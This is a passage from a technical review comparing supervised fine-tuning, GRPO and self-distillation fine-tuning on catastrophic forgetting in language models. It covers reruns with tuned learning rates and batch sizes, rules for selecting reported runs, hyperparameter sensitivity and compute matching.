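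Smaller batches also give noisier gradients, because each gradient is averaged over fewer examples. Large steps in a noisy direction can be harmful, so high learning rates are often paired with large batches. At low rates the noise seems to matter less. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with batches of 16, 32 and 64. Below the learning rate at which forgetting became severe, batches of 16 generally matched or beat the larger ones on new-task gain without causing more forgetting. They attributed this to the extra steps taken with smaller batches. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied between tasks and methods.

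The ceiling is a guide to how much a run can learn, but not to how much it will forget. Joshi and colleagues used several distance measures to track how far the parameters moved, and saw no noticeable difference between the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that didn't.

### Rerunning four of the comparisons

The most direct evidence on RL comes from four comparisons by Chen and colleagues that Joshi and colleagues repeated: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, each trained on MMLU and on IFEval. They used the original training data and evaluation code, trained for two epochs and ran three seeds. For each case they ran SFT at a setting intended to reproduce the original result, SFT with only the learning rate and batch size changed, and GRPO. Each figure below is a mean with the standard deviation between seeds, and a negative drop is an improvement:

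| Model and new task | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | SFT, original | 0.00005 | 128 | 9.34 ± 1.42 | 33.00 ± 0.39 |
| | SFT, gentler | 0.00001 | 16 | 12.13 ± 0.57 | −0.55 ± 0.17 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 11.95 ± 3.90 | 1.22 ± 0.23 |
| 8B, IFEval | SFT, original | 0.00005 | 128 | 22.56 ± 0.96 | 25.92 ± 0.76 |
| | SFT, gentler | 0.000005 | 32 | 18.16 ± 0.28 | 1.60 ± 0.47 |
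| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.39 ± 1.28 | 1.97 ± 0.78 |
| 1B, MMLU | SFT, original | 0.0001 | 128 | 4.32 ± 0.54 | 24.00 ± 0.21 |
| | SFT, gentler | 0.00002 | 16 | 6.23 ± 0.36 | 2.72 ± 0.02 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 8.65 ± 0.44 | 0.09 ± 0.35 |
| 1B, IFEval | SFT, original | 0.0001 | 128 | 26.25 ± 0.85 | 20.77 ± 0.58 |
| | SFT, gentler | 0.00002 | 16 | 24.61 ± 1.12 | 3.88 ± 0.28 |
| | GRPO | 0.000005 | 32 | 21.60 ± 0.63 | 0.26 ± 0.29 |

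With the 8B model on MMLU, the gentler settings turned a 33-point drop in earlier ability into a slight improvement and also raised the gain on the new task. The original SFT run was worse on both measures, so its greater forgetting didn't come with a larger gain. The same is true of the 1B model on MMLU. For the 8B model, SFT and GRPO ended with almost the same average gain, although GRPO's varied much more between seeds. SFT also kept slightly more of the model's earlier ability.

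GRPO retains some advantage in the other three cases. The advantage is clearest for the 1B model on MMLU, where GRPO gained 2.4 points more than the gentler SFT run and dropped 2.6 points less. On IFEval with the 8B model, GRPO gained 3.2 points more for about the same drop. On IFEval with the 1B model, SFT gained 3 points more but also dropped 3.6 points more, so neither method is better on both measures. Under the original settings, SFT had dropped over 20 points more than GRPO in all three cases, and the choice of learning rate and batch size accounts for most of that gap.

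The rough ceiling on movement also helps explain the gains. In three of the four cases, the gentler SFT run had a ceiling 1.6 times the original's and gained more or nearly as much. In the fourth, IFEval with the 8B model, the gentler run took four times as many steps, each a tenth as long, so its ceiling was 0.4 times the original's, and it gained 4.4 points less. That run may have trained too little, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

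The reruns favour SFT in one respect, because Joshi and colleagues varied its learning rate and batch size but ran GRPO at a single setting, with a constant learning rate and five answers per prompt. They used no drift penalty for the 8B model on MMLU and a penalty weight of 0.05 elsewhere. A sweep of GRPO settings might have found runs with more gain, less forgetting or steadier results across seeds. The reruns show that much of SFT's reported forgetting was avoidable, but not how the best SFT runs compare with the best GRPO runs.

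It is also unclear which learning rate Chen and colleagues originally used. Their appendix gives 0.000005 for the 8B model, while Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the released SFT training script. If the original runs used the lower rate, a high learning rate could not explain their forgetting. The results suggest they used the higher one. At 0.00005, the reruns dropped 33.0 points on MMLU and 25.9 on IFEval, close to the published 38.5 and 27.8. At 0.000005, SFT on IFEval dropped only 1.6 points, even though a smaller batch meant more steps than in the original. The appendix may give the RL rate, since the GRPO reruns also used 0.000005.

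### The missing run on IFEval

The case of the 8B model on IFEval shows how much can depend on a run that nobody has reported. The two SFT runs have gains of 18.16 and 22.56, and GRPO's gain of 21.39 lies between them. A straight line between the SFT runs gives the following drop at GRPO's gain:

$$1.60 + \frac{21.39 - 18.16}{22.56 - 18.16}\,(25.92 - 1.60) \approx 19.5$$

GRPO's drop was 1.97, compared with an estimated 19.5 for SFT at equal gain, which would mean SFT forgets about ten times as much. But the 19.5 is interpolated between two points with no SFT runs between them, and an exponential curve through the same points gives 12.4. If SFT's curve stays flat until a gain of about 22 and then rises steeply, SFT's true drop could be close to 2.

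A developer could reach this point on the straight line by keeping both SFT models and sending 73% of prompts, chosen at random, to the more aggressive one. On average, this would give a gain of 21.39 and a drop of 19.5. SFT can therefore achieve that gain with a drop of at most 19.5, and possibly much less. The original SFT run on MMLU was far from the best available trade-off, and the one on IFEval may have been too.

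Further SFT runs between the two tested settings would show whether GRPO has a real advantage here. One candidate is a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 32, which doubles the gentler run's ceiling. Another is the same rate with a batch size of 16, the setting that worked on MMLU. If either gained about 21 points with a drop near 2, SFT would match this GRPO run. If every SFT run with a gain above 20 lost 6 points or more, GRPO's advantage would be real. Each setting would need several seeds, because GRPO's gain had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. GRPO's learning rate should be swept too, since a different rate might improve or worsen its result.

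### Tool use, and two tasks in sequence

Joshi and colleagues applied the same test to the tool-use task from the SDFT study, using Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared the two SFT runs from the previous section whose accuracies differ by a single question. The aggressive run cut the model's IFEval score from 73% to 40% and its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 64% to 47%. The gentler run left the scores at 70% and 61%.

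An SDFT run reached the same accuracy as the aggressive SFT run, 67.35%, with an average drop of 0.6 points in general ability. This on-policy method appears to preserve about 10 points more general ability than the aggressive SFT run, but less than 1 point more than the gentler one.

Tuning may not fully explain the earlier findings on this task. Even when Joshi and colleagues chose settings purely for new-task accuracy, they had trouble reproducing as much SFT forgetting as the SDFT study had reported, and they could not identify the cause.

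They also trained the model on two tasks in a row, chemistry questions and then tool use, for two epochs each. This is a harder test because the second task can erase what the model learned from the first. With SFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 32 throughout, the model finished with 64.26% on tool use, but it had lost much of its new skill in chemistry and some of its general abilities. The run would look like a success if judged only by its tool-use score.

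They then repeated the sequence, changing only the tool-use phase, where they lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16. The model learned both tasks and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as under SDFT. The chemistry phase still used the aggressive settings, so the damage in the original sequence must have come mainly from the tool-use phase. In a longer sequence that added legal questions as a third task, SFT again avoided catastrophic forgetting.

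The two experiments are evidence against the idea that SFT must forget because it is off-policy. Neither included GRPO, so they don't show whether RL would have done even better.

### Evidence that a small learning rate is not enough

Chen and colleagues, however, concluded that SFT typically needs a high learning rate to perform well on the new task, and that this often causes severe forgetting. They trained a model on correct answers that it had written before training began, using learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, for two epochs and for ten. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but even after ten epochs it did not reach the new-task accuracy that the higher rate achieved.

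Batch size could account for much of the disagreement with the later reruns. The original study's standard batch size was 128, or 64 for Countdown. If it stayed the same in this test, ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 took five times as many steps as two epochs at 0.0001, but each step was a tenth as long, so the maximum distance the weights could move was still only half as large. The test did not include the combination of short steps and small batches that worked in the reruns.

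The training data also differed. The reruns used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, while this test used the model's own. A model's own answers are already fairly probable under it, so training on each one changes it less, and prompts it never solved supply no answers at all. Learning at a low rate may therefore be slower with this data. The model in this test was probably small, since 0.0001 was the default learning rate for the 1B and 1.5B models. The gentler reruns of the 1B model used 0.00002, which is between the two rates tested here. SFT at that rate still scored below GRPO on MMLU, so the original conclusion may hold in part for small models.

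The sweep by Shenfeld and colleagues is harder to explain away, because it included SFT at a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 16, and RL still did better on all three language tasks. RL may have done better because 0.00001 was too high for their model, Qwen 2.5 3B. When Lin and colleagues trained this model on MedCalc, it lost 29 points more general ability at 0.000005 than at 0.000001. The lowest rate in the sweep was 0.00001, twice the higher of those two rates.

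The training answers may have made this worse on maths. Shenfeld and colleagues took those answers from DeepSeek-R1, whose long reasoning probably contains many tokens to which a 3B model assigns low probability. If so, the theory from Lin and colleagues predicts a low safe learning rate. Maths was the task on which even small SFT gains came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities. Adding learning rates of 0.000001 to 0.000005 to the sweep, with small batches, would test this explanation.

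The range of learning rates explains the chemistry results less well. Shenfeld and colleagues found substantial forgetting at high accuracy on this task in Qwen 2.5 7B as well. Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on chemistry questions from the same source, at a learning rate of 0.00003 and a batch size of 16. It gained 34.6 points on the task, and its prior abilities dropped by 1.4 points. Shenfeld and colleagues' grid for the 3B model included that combination. If their 7B runs used the same grid, the range of learning rates cannot explain the difference.

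The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to be the reason either. Over the six kinds of ability that both studies tested, the drop in the newer run is only 0.8 points. The difference may come from the training answers, since GPT-4o wrote those in the original sweep, whereas Joshi and colleagues used the ones released with the SDFT study. Evaluation details such as prompt formatting could also matter. Training on both sets of answers at the same settings, and scoring every model with the same code, would separate these possibilities. Until someone does this, the studies' disagreement on the chemistry result remains unresolved.

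### Why equal learning rates are not a fair match

Giving SFT and RL the same learning rate does not avoid these problems, because the learning rate only scales an update, and the two methods' gradients differ in both size and noise.

SFT gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO's weights depend on how many answers in the group are right. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. For one right answer in five this is 2, as in the earlier Countdown example, and for one in 64 it is 7.9. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026), subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. The one right answer in five then has an advantage of 0.8. So even two versions of GRPO can produce gradients of quite different sizes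 at the same learning rate.

AdamW removes part of this difference. If every gradient in a run were 2.5 times as large, AdamW would divide by an estimate of their size that was also 2.5 times as large, and the updates would hardly change. But GRPO's gradients change in size during training, because as the model improves, more groups contain only right answers, which all have an advantage of zero.

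AdamW doesn't remove noise from the gradient. An SFT example pulls the model towards the same text each time it appears, while GRPO samples new answers. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not that token helped. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so much of the individual answers' contributions cancels out. The useful part of GRPO's gradient should therefore be small compared with its random variation.

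Suppose that a parameter's gradient has a steady part $m$ and random variation with standard deviation $s$. AdamW divides by roughly $\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}$, so the steady movement per step at learning rate $\eta$ is about

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}}$$

Steady progress per step is 0.71 times the learning rate if the noise is as large as the steady part, and 0.10 times if the noise is ten times as large. Two methods with these noise levels would therefore differ sevenfold in steady progress at the same learning rate. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same rate could be high for SFT and low for GRPO.

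In SFT, a low learning rate also helps keep the model near its starting point. Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that RL methods often do this explicitly, through means such as a drift penalty or limits on each update. Ordinary SFT relies on indirect restraints, such as a low learning rate or early stopping. Raising the learning rate in SFT therefore loosens one of its few restraints, while an RL run with a drift penalty keeps that penalty at any learning rate.

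It is fairer to sweep each method over its own range of learning rates and batch sizes, and to extend the range whenever the best runs lie at its edge. The two ranges need not overlap. In the reruns on IFEval with the 8B model, the gentler SFT run and GRPO happened to use the same learning rate (0.000005) and batch size (32), and GRPO gained 3.2 points more. SFT may have needed a higher rate to do its best, so this gap doesn't show that GRPO learns more than SFT under equal conditions.

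## Choosing which run to report

A sweep can produce dozens of models per method, but a paper usually reports one. Write $G(\lambda)$ and $D(\lambda)$ for the gain and drop of the run with settings $\lambda$, such as its learning rate and batch size. A researcher can choose by any of these rules:

- The gain rule takes the run with the largest gain, $\arg\max_\lambda G(\lambda)$.
- The joint rule takes the run with the largest joint score, $\arg\max_\lambda\,[G(\lambda) - D(\lambda)]$.
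- The budget rule takes the largest gain among runs whose drop stays within a limit $\epsilon$: $\arg\max_\lambda G(\lambda)$ subject to $D(\lambda) \le \epsilon$.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the gain rule when they introduced SDFT. For each method, they reported the run that scored best on the new task's validation questions. Joshi and colleagues argue that studies of forgetting should use the joint rule or the budget rule instead.

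The choice can reverse a comparison. Here are six invented runs, three from each of two methods:

| Run | Gain | Drop | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| A2 | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| A3 | 27 | 12 | 15 |
| B1 | 20 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| B2 | 23 | 3.5 | 19.5 |
| B3 | 26 | 5 | 21 |

The rules lead to these comparisons:

| Rule | Method A | Method B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A3 | B3 | A gains 1 point more and drops 7 points more |
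| Joint score | A2 | B3 | A scores 1.5 points higher and drops half as much |
| Budget of 2 points | A1 | B1 | B gains 2 points more |
| Budget of 3 points | A2 | B1 | A gains 5 points more |

A paper using the gain rule would report that method A forgets more than twice as much as method B for almost the same gain, but the same runs would support the opposite conclusion under the joint rule.

How much the rule matters depends on the shape of the learning-forgetting curve. *Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning* describes two patterns in SFT. In some cases, learning and forgetting rise together gradually, so the rule reflects how much forgetting the researcher will accept. In others, a small change in settings causes catastrophic forgetting with no further learning. Runs on either side of this cliff have similar gains, so a researcher who selects by gain may pick the one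 with catastrophic forgetting by chance.

### How SDFT works

SDFT needs the same data as SFT, a prompt $x$ with a demonstration $y^*$, but trains the model on its own answers. One training step goes as follows:

1. The student, which is the model in its current state, sees only the prompt and writes an answer $\hat y$.
2. The teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model, sees the prompt, the demonstration and a request for a response of its own.
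3. The teacher reads the student's answer and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
5. The teacher's parameters $\bar\theta$ move a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the student's parameters $\theta$.

At position $t$ of the student's answer, let $q_t$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $p_t$ the student's. The loss adds up the KL divergence between them over all positions and averages the total over the answers that the student samples:

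$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\Big]$$

The teacher follows $\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta + \alpha\,\theta$. The starting model's share of the teacher falls to half after about 69 steps at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 14 steps at $\alpha = 0.05$.

In the earlier Countdown prompt, the numbers are 3, 7 and 25 and the target is 46. If the student writes "25 × 3 − 7", a teacher shown the demonstration 7 × 3 + 25 will probably give a plus sign after "25" a higher probability than the student did, and the update raises the student's probability of writing one there. SFT would instead train the student on the text of the demonstration, while GRPO would give the whole wrong answer a single low score.

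SDFT relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of examples unaided and all of them with the demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model was also closer to the starting model than an SFT-trained model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26, which gives some reason to expect less forgetting. But with a 3B model, which learned too little from the demonstrations, SDFT did worse than SFT on the new task.

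SDFT and RL both train on answers from the current model, but RL with a verifiable reward checks whether an answer is right. SDFT has no such check, and its teacher may assign a higher probability to one phrasing or style of reasoning than to another that is equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT with reverse KL is equivalent to a policy-gradient method whose reward is the increase in an answer's log-probability when the demonstration is added to the model's context. But they found that forward KL, as in the loss above, worked better in practice, and the derivation doesn't cover it.

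Results for SDFT are therefore only indirect evidence about RL. They test whether on-policy data protects against forgetting, which is one proposed explanation of RL's advantage, but they don't measure forgetting under RL itself.

On-policy methods can differ widely in how much they forget. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a close relative of SDFT that also uses a better-informed copy of the model as teacher. It trained models with each method on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the maths stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on competition maths, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%, while GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. A tie between SFT and SDFT would therefore not imply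 a tie between SFT and GRPO.

### SFT and SDFT under the three rules

Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a US multiple-choice law exam. They tried seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 for both methods, and also tried $\alpha$ at 0.01 and 0.05 for SDFT. They trained each combination for two epochs with three seeds. The retention suite covered nine abilities, including two kinds of safety behaviour.

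They chose settings by the average validation score over the three seeds, then reported results on separate test questions. The bar exam had 230 validation questions and 920 test questions. Many of these reword questions from the training set, so a gain there partly reflects recall. For tool use, they used the same 97 available questions to choose settings and to report results.

The joint rule gave these results, with standard deviations between seeds:

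| New task | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain | Drop | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 0.00003 | 16 | 34.6 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 33.2 |
| | SDFT | 0.00003 | 16 | 37.0 ± 0.7 | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 0.00002 | 16 | 28.5 ± 2.6 | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 25.8 |
| | SDFT | 0.00003 | 32 | 28.5 ± 2.6 | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 0.00005 | 16 | 23.3 ± 1.2 | 9.9 ± 1.7 | 13.4 |
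| | SDFT | 0.00004 | 16 | 26.7 ± 2.5 | 5.4 ± 0.6 | 21.3 |

On science and tool use, the joint scores differ by less than a point, well within the variation between seeds. SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained more and dropped about half as much. Its 7.9-point lead in joint score is about four standard errors, if gains and drops vary independently between seeds.

Qwen 2.5 14B showed the same pattern, with joint scores of 25.2 for SFT and 26.7 for SDFT on science, 5.9 and 4.9 on tool use, and 14.5 and 21.7 on the bar exam.

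In the 7B science results, SFT appears to forget less than SDFT under the joint rule, with a drop of 1.4 points compared with 3.2, but more under the gain rule, with a drop of 8.5 points compared with 6.4. Choosing runs by gain alone increased the gain by 2.2 points for SFT and about 1.3 points for SDFT. On tool use, both rules led to the same runs. On the bar exam, only SDFT's run changed, with the gain rule adding 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of drop.

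The budget rule gave these gains:

| New task | Method | Budget of 2 points | Budget of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 ± 1.2 | 35.6 ± 2.2 |
| | SDFT | 31.2 ± 1.8 | 36.0 ± 0.5 |
| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| | SDFT | 27.1 ± 2.6 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 7.3 ± 0.3 | 7.3 ± 0.3 |
| | SDFT | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 18.5 ± 1.9 |

On the bar exam, SFT and SDFT have similar gains, 7.3 and 8.6, under a 2-point budget for the validation drop. Raising the budget to 3 points leaves SFT at 7.3 but raises SDFT to 18.5, because an SDFT run with a larger gain becomes eligible and no such SFT run does. On science, the same change turns SFT's 3.4-point lead into a tie.

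Such jumps are a weakness of the budget rule. A change of a few tenths of a point in a measured drop can move a run across the limit, and a researcher who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose the outcome. Plotting the best gain at every budget avoids both problems. A single budget makes sense if the application requires one, for instance when a developer has promised a customer that its existing uses will lose no more than 2 points.

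### What the joint score weighs

The joint score weights a point of gain and a point of average drop equally. A more general version is $G(\lambda) - w\,D(\lambda)$, where $w$ is the weight on drop. Setting $w = 0$ gives the gain rule. On a smooth frontier, the best run is where one more point of gain adds $1/w$ points of drop.

The choice of $w = 1$ is arbitrary. A model that will replace a general assistant may need a much higher weight than one that will only answer chemistry questions. For the two science runs chosen by the joint rule, SDFT gained 2.4 points more than SFT and dropped 1.8 points more, so it comes out ahead if $w$ is below about 1.3 and behind if $w$ is higher. On the bar exam, SDFT's run was better on both measures, so it beats SFT's run at any weight. A comparison that holds over a wide range of weights is much more convincing than one that depends on $w = 1$.

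Weighting the gain and the average drop equally also gives each earlier ability only one ninth the weight of the new one, because the drop averages nine abilities and the gain comes from a single task. In the SDFT run on science, instruction following fell by 15.6 points, but this added only 1.7 points to the average drop. A researcher who cares about a particular ability can give it a larger weight or its own budget.

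Points on different tests also represent different amounts of learning. Qwen 2.5 14B started at 62% on tool use and the 7B model at 41%, so the larger model had less room to improve. A given drop is larger relative to the 14B model's gains of about 7 points than to the 7B model's 28.5, even though both models finished near 69% accuracy.

### Testing the choice on new data

Choosing a run by its test score inflates that score because it favors lucky runs. Tool use is the only task here with this problem. Joshi and colleagues tried taking validation questions from the training data, but these differed too much from the test questions to be useful for choosing runs. On their other tasks, they reached the same overall conclusions when they used all the questions for both choosing and reporting. But tool use has only 97 questions, so the tie there is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

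Even a separate validation set only measures how well a method does after tuning on the same task. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, propose the stricter test of tuning a method on one dataset and then applying the chosen settings to a different dataset divided into the same number of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments on image classifiers that learn new categories in stages, most of the leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance under this test. The equivalent here would be to choose settings for SFT and SDFT on chemistry, then report both methods' results on the bar exam with those settings.

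The grid can also limit the result. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that if the best setting is at the end of the range, the range may have been too narrow. For each of the 7B and 14B models, five of the six runs that the joint rule selected used a batch size of 16, the smallest in the grid, so batches of 8 might have improved either method.

### The best run and the range of good runs

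"SDFT forgets less than SFT" could mean that SDFT's best run has a better trade-off than SFT's best run. It could also mean that SDFT forgets less over a wider range of settings, so a poor choice of settings does less harm. A developer who can try every setting and measure every ability only needs to compare the best runs, but one who has to guess the settings will care more about the range.

A method can have one advantage without the other. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference. Let $S_t(\lambda)$ be a method's score on task $t$, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. Over $T$ tasks, its sensitivity is

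$$\Phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max_\lambda S_t(\lambda) \;-\; \max_\lambda \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} S_t(\lambda)$$

Suppose a method scores 30 and 10 on two tasks at a low learning rate, and 14 and 30 at a high one. It averages 30 when tuned separately for each task, but 22 with the best single learning rate. The difference, 8, is its sensitivity. When Adkins and colleagues tested variants of PPO on simulated robots, the variants that raised tuned performance also raised sensitivity. Some benchmarks now reward low sensitivity. For example, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a contest in which one configuration must work on nine training problems.

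Joshi and colleagues did find SDFT more robust to the learning rate. They counted a drop above 2 points as mild forgetting and one above 12 as catastrophic. On all three tasks, forgetting stayed mild over a wider range of learning rates with SDFT than with SFT, and this range could overlap more with the rates that gave nearly the best gains. Beyond the catastrophic threshold, SDFT also lost less than SFT, especially on tool use and the bar exam.

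The comparison somewhat favors SDFT. At each learning rate, Joshi and colleagues chose the remaining settings by joint score, taking the best of six combinations for SDFT and the best of three for SFT. A wide range between mild and catastrophic forgetting means that forgetting grows gradually, not that it starts later. On science, forgetting may have started earlier for SDFT, since SDFT gained less than SFT under the 2-point budget.

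The evidence is mixed on whether one learning rate suits several tasks. For the 7B model, the joint rule selected SFT rates from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and SDFT rates from 0.00003 to 0.00004, a narrower range. For the 14B model, SDFT had the wider range, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, compared with 0.00002 to 0.00004 for SFT.

SDFT also requires choosing how the teacher follows the student during training, and a poor choice can hurt results. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training became unstable when the teacher was simply the current student, and that a frozen teacher gave worse results. But when Wang and colleagues used SDPO on maths, the model averaged 71.9% over five benchmarks with a frozen teacher and 65.3% with a teacher that moved 5% of the way to the student at every step. The untrained model averaged 67.4%.

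SDFT may be robust for some reason other than its on-policy data. Piskorz and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones, using answers from either the small model or the large one. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11 to 14 points, and the source of the answers made only a modest difference. The teachers in that study were trained separately, whereas SDFT's teacher starts as a copy of the model itself, which could explain some of SDFT's robustness.

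### When earlier abilities cannot be measured

Robustness matters most when nobody can test what the model is losing, either because an ability has no benchmark or because the developer doesn't know which abilities users depend on. *A continual learning survey* (2019) points out that tuning on data from earlier tasks violates a basic assumption of continual learning, that this data is no longer available. Results tuned this way may be too optimistic.

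A developer in this position can't use the joint or budget rule, so the relevant comparison is between runs chosen by gain alone. In the 7B sweep, the drops for these runs were 8.5 points for SFT and 6.4 for SDFT on science, 2.8 and 2.1 on tool use, and 9.9 and 8.5 on the bar exam. SDFT gained at least as much as SFT each time and forgot less, but only by about 1 or 2 points. It also takes more compute to train.

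Shenfeld and colleagues had found much larger differences with the same rule. After training on science, the average score over six earlier abilities fell by 12.1 points with SFT and 1.0 with SDFT. After training on tool use, it fell by 9.5 points with SFT and 0.1 with SDFT. This is the unexplained discrepancy described in the previous section.

KL divergence between the trained and starting models on new-task prompts might warn of forgetting without requiring any old benchmarks. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, reported that forgetting depends on this divergence. But *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) found only a weak relationship across 27 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, which were trained by on-policy self-distillation with different tasks and different information shown to the teacher. The rank correlation between KL divergence and the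 change in earlier abilities was −0.19 when divergence was measured per token and −0.48 when it was measured per answer, where −1 would mean that more divergence always went with more forgetting. All 27 runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, and none changed the average score on earlier abilities by more than 3 points. KL divergence might still distinguish mild from catastrophic forgetting, but it seems a poor guide to choosing among runs with such small changes.

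Another option is to accept a slightly smaller gain to guard against forgetting. The continual learning survey first finds the best accuracy a model can reach on the new task, then starts with strong protection against forgetting and loosens it until accuracy comes close enough to that level. For SFT, one could similarly take the lowest learning rate whose gain is within 3 points of the best. This rule needs no data on earlier abilities. On science, the run chosen by the joint rule was 2.2 points below the largest gain, so it would have been within the 3-point limit.

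### Testing fewer settings

If the old benchmarks exist but are expensive to run, a developer can test fewer settings. Joshi and colleagues propose this search for SFT:

1. Fix the smallest batch size and train at the middle learning rate in the grid.
2. If the drop exceeds 2 points, try lower rates. Otherwise try higher ones. Halve the remaining range each time until no rates are left.
3. Take the run with the highest joint score and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate. If the score improves, repeat the search at that batch size. Otherwise stop.

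With seven learning rates, steps 1 and 2 together test three settings. In all three 7B sweeps, the larger batch in step 3 did not improve the result, so the search tested four settings instead of 21. It found the same run as the full sweep on science and tool use. On the bar exam, it found a run with a joint score 2.7 points lower than the full sweep's best run. Three well-chosen benchmarks were also enough to replace all nine during tuning.

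The search missed the best run on the bar exam because of its 2-point threshold. It starts at a learning rate of 0.00003, and if the drop there had been within 2 points, it would have tried 0.00005 next and found the best run. The drop must have been larger, so the search moved to lower rates. The joint rule ranks the 0.00005 run best because its higher gain outweighs its 9.9-point drop, but a developer with a strict limit on forgetting might prefer the run that the search found.

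Joshi and colleagues tested the search on sweeps they had already completed, and they based its small-batch starting point on observations from their own experiments. A fairer test would use new tasks and models. They also did not try the search on GRPO, which would probably need more seeds per setting because its results can vary so much between seeds.

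## Matching steps, samples and compute

RL has to generate its own training answers, so a single RL run can cost more than a whole SFT sweep. Researchers can match the two methods in several ways, and each leaves something else unequal:

| Held equal | What remains unequal | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | SFT also gets a finished answer to each prompt, while RL gets many attempts at it | SFT if the model rarely solves the prompts itself, RL if it often does |
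| Epochs | RL trains on several answers per prompt in each epoch, SFT usually on one | RL, which gets far more compute |
| Optimiser steps | SFT tends to learn more per step, and an RL step usually costs more | SFT on gain, RL on retention |
| Tokens trained on | RL also has to generate its tokens, and SFT may have to repeat its data | SFT at small budgets, RL at large ones |
| Arithmetic operations | RL's running time is longer than the count suggests, and somebody has to supply SFT's answers | RL if the comparison ignores running time, SFT if it ignores the cost of answers |
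| Cost of the whole sweep | SFT can try many more settings | SFT |

Matching optimiser steps is especially likely to mislead. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 3B learned science questions faster under SFT than under RL, but that SFT disrupted more of the model's internal circuits and caused more forgetting. If both runs stopped after the same number of steps, SFT would be further along its curve of forgetting against task gain.

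### Counting arithmetic operations

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Computing the gradient takes about $4N$ more. SFT does both for every token it trains on, so it uses about $6N$ operations per token. On-policy RL also has to generate each token before training on it, which adds about $2N$ and brings the total to about $8N$. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) use this total in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*.

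A drift penalty adds compute because the reference model must also process every sampled token. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count another $2N$ for this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, bringing the total to $10N$.

Let $G$ be the number of answers RL samples per prompt, $E$ the number of epochs, $L$ the average answer length and $cN$ the cost of each sampled token. On the same prompts, the ratio of costs is

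$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{SFT}}} = \frac{c\,G\,E_{\text{RL}}\,L_{\text{RL}}}{6\,E_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Suppose a researcher trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, with answers of 500 tokens for both methods:

| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | 1 | 64 |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |
| Batch | 16 examples | 8 prompts |
| Optimiser steps | 125 | 125 |
| Tokens trained on | 1 million | 32 million |
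| Operations per token | $6N$ | $8N$ |
| Total operations | $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{17}$ |

The RL run uses about 43 times as much compute as the SFT run, even though both use the same prompts and take the same number of steps. These batch sizes, epochs and group size come from the language sweep by Shenfeld and colleagues, which also included RL runs that trained twice on each batch of sampled answers. Training twice raises the compute to $14N$ per sampled token and the ratio to 75. With a single pass and a drift penalty, the compute would be $10N$ per sampled token and the ratio 53.

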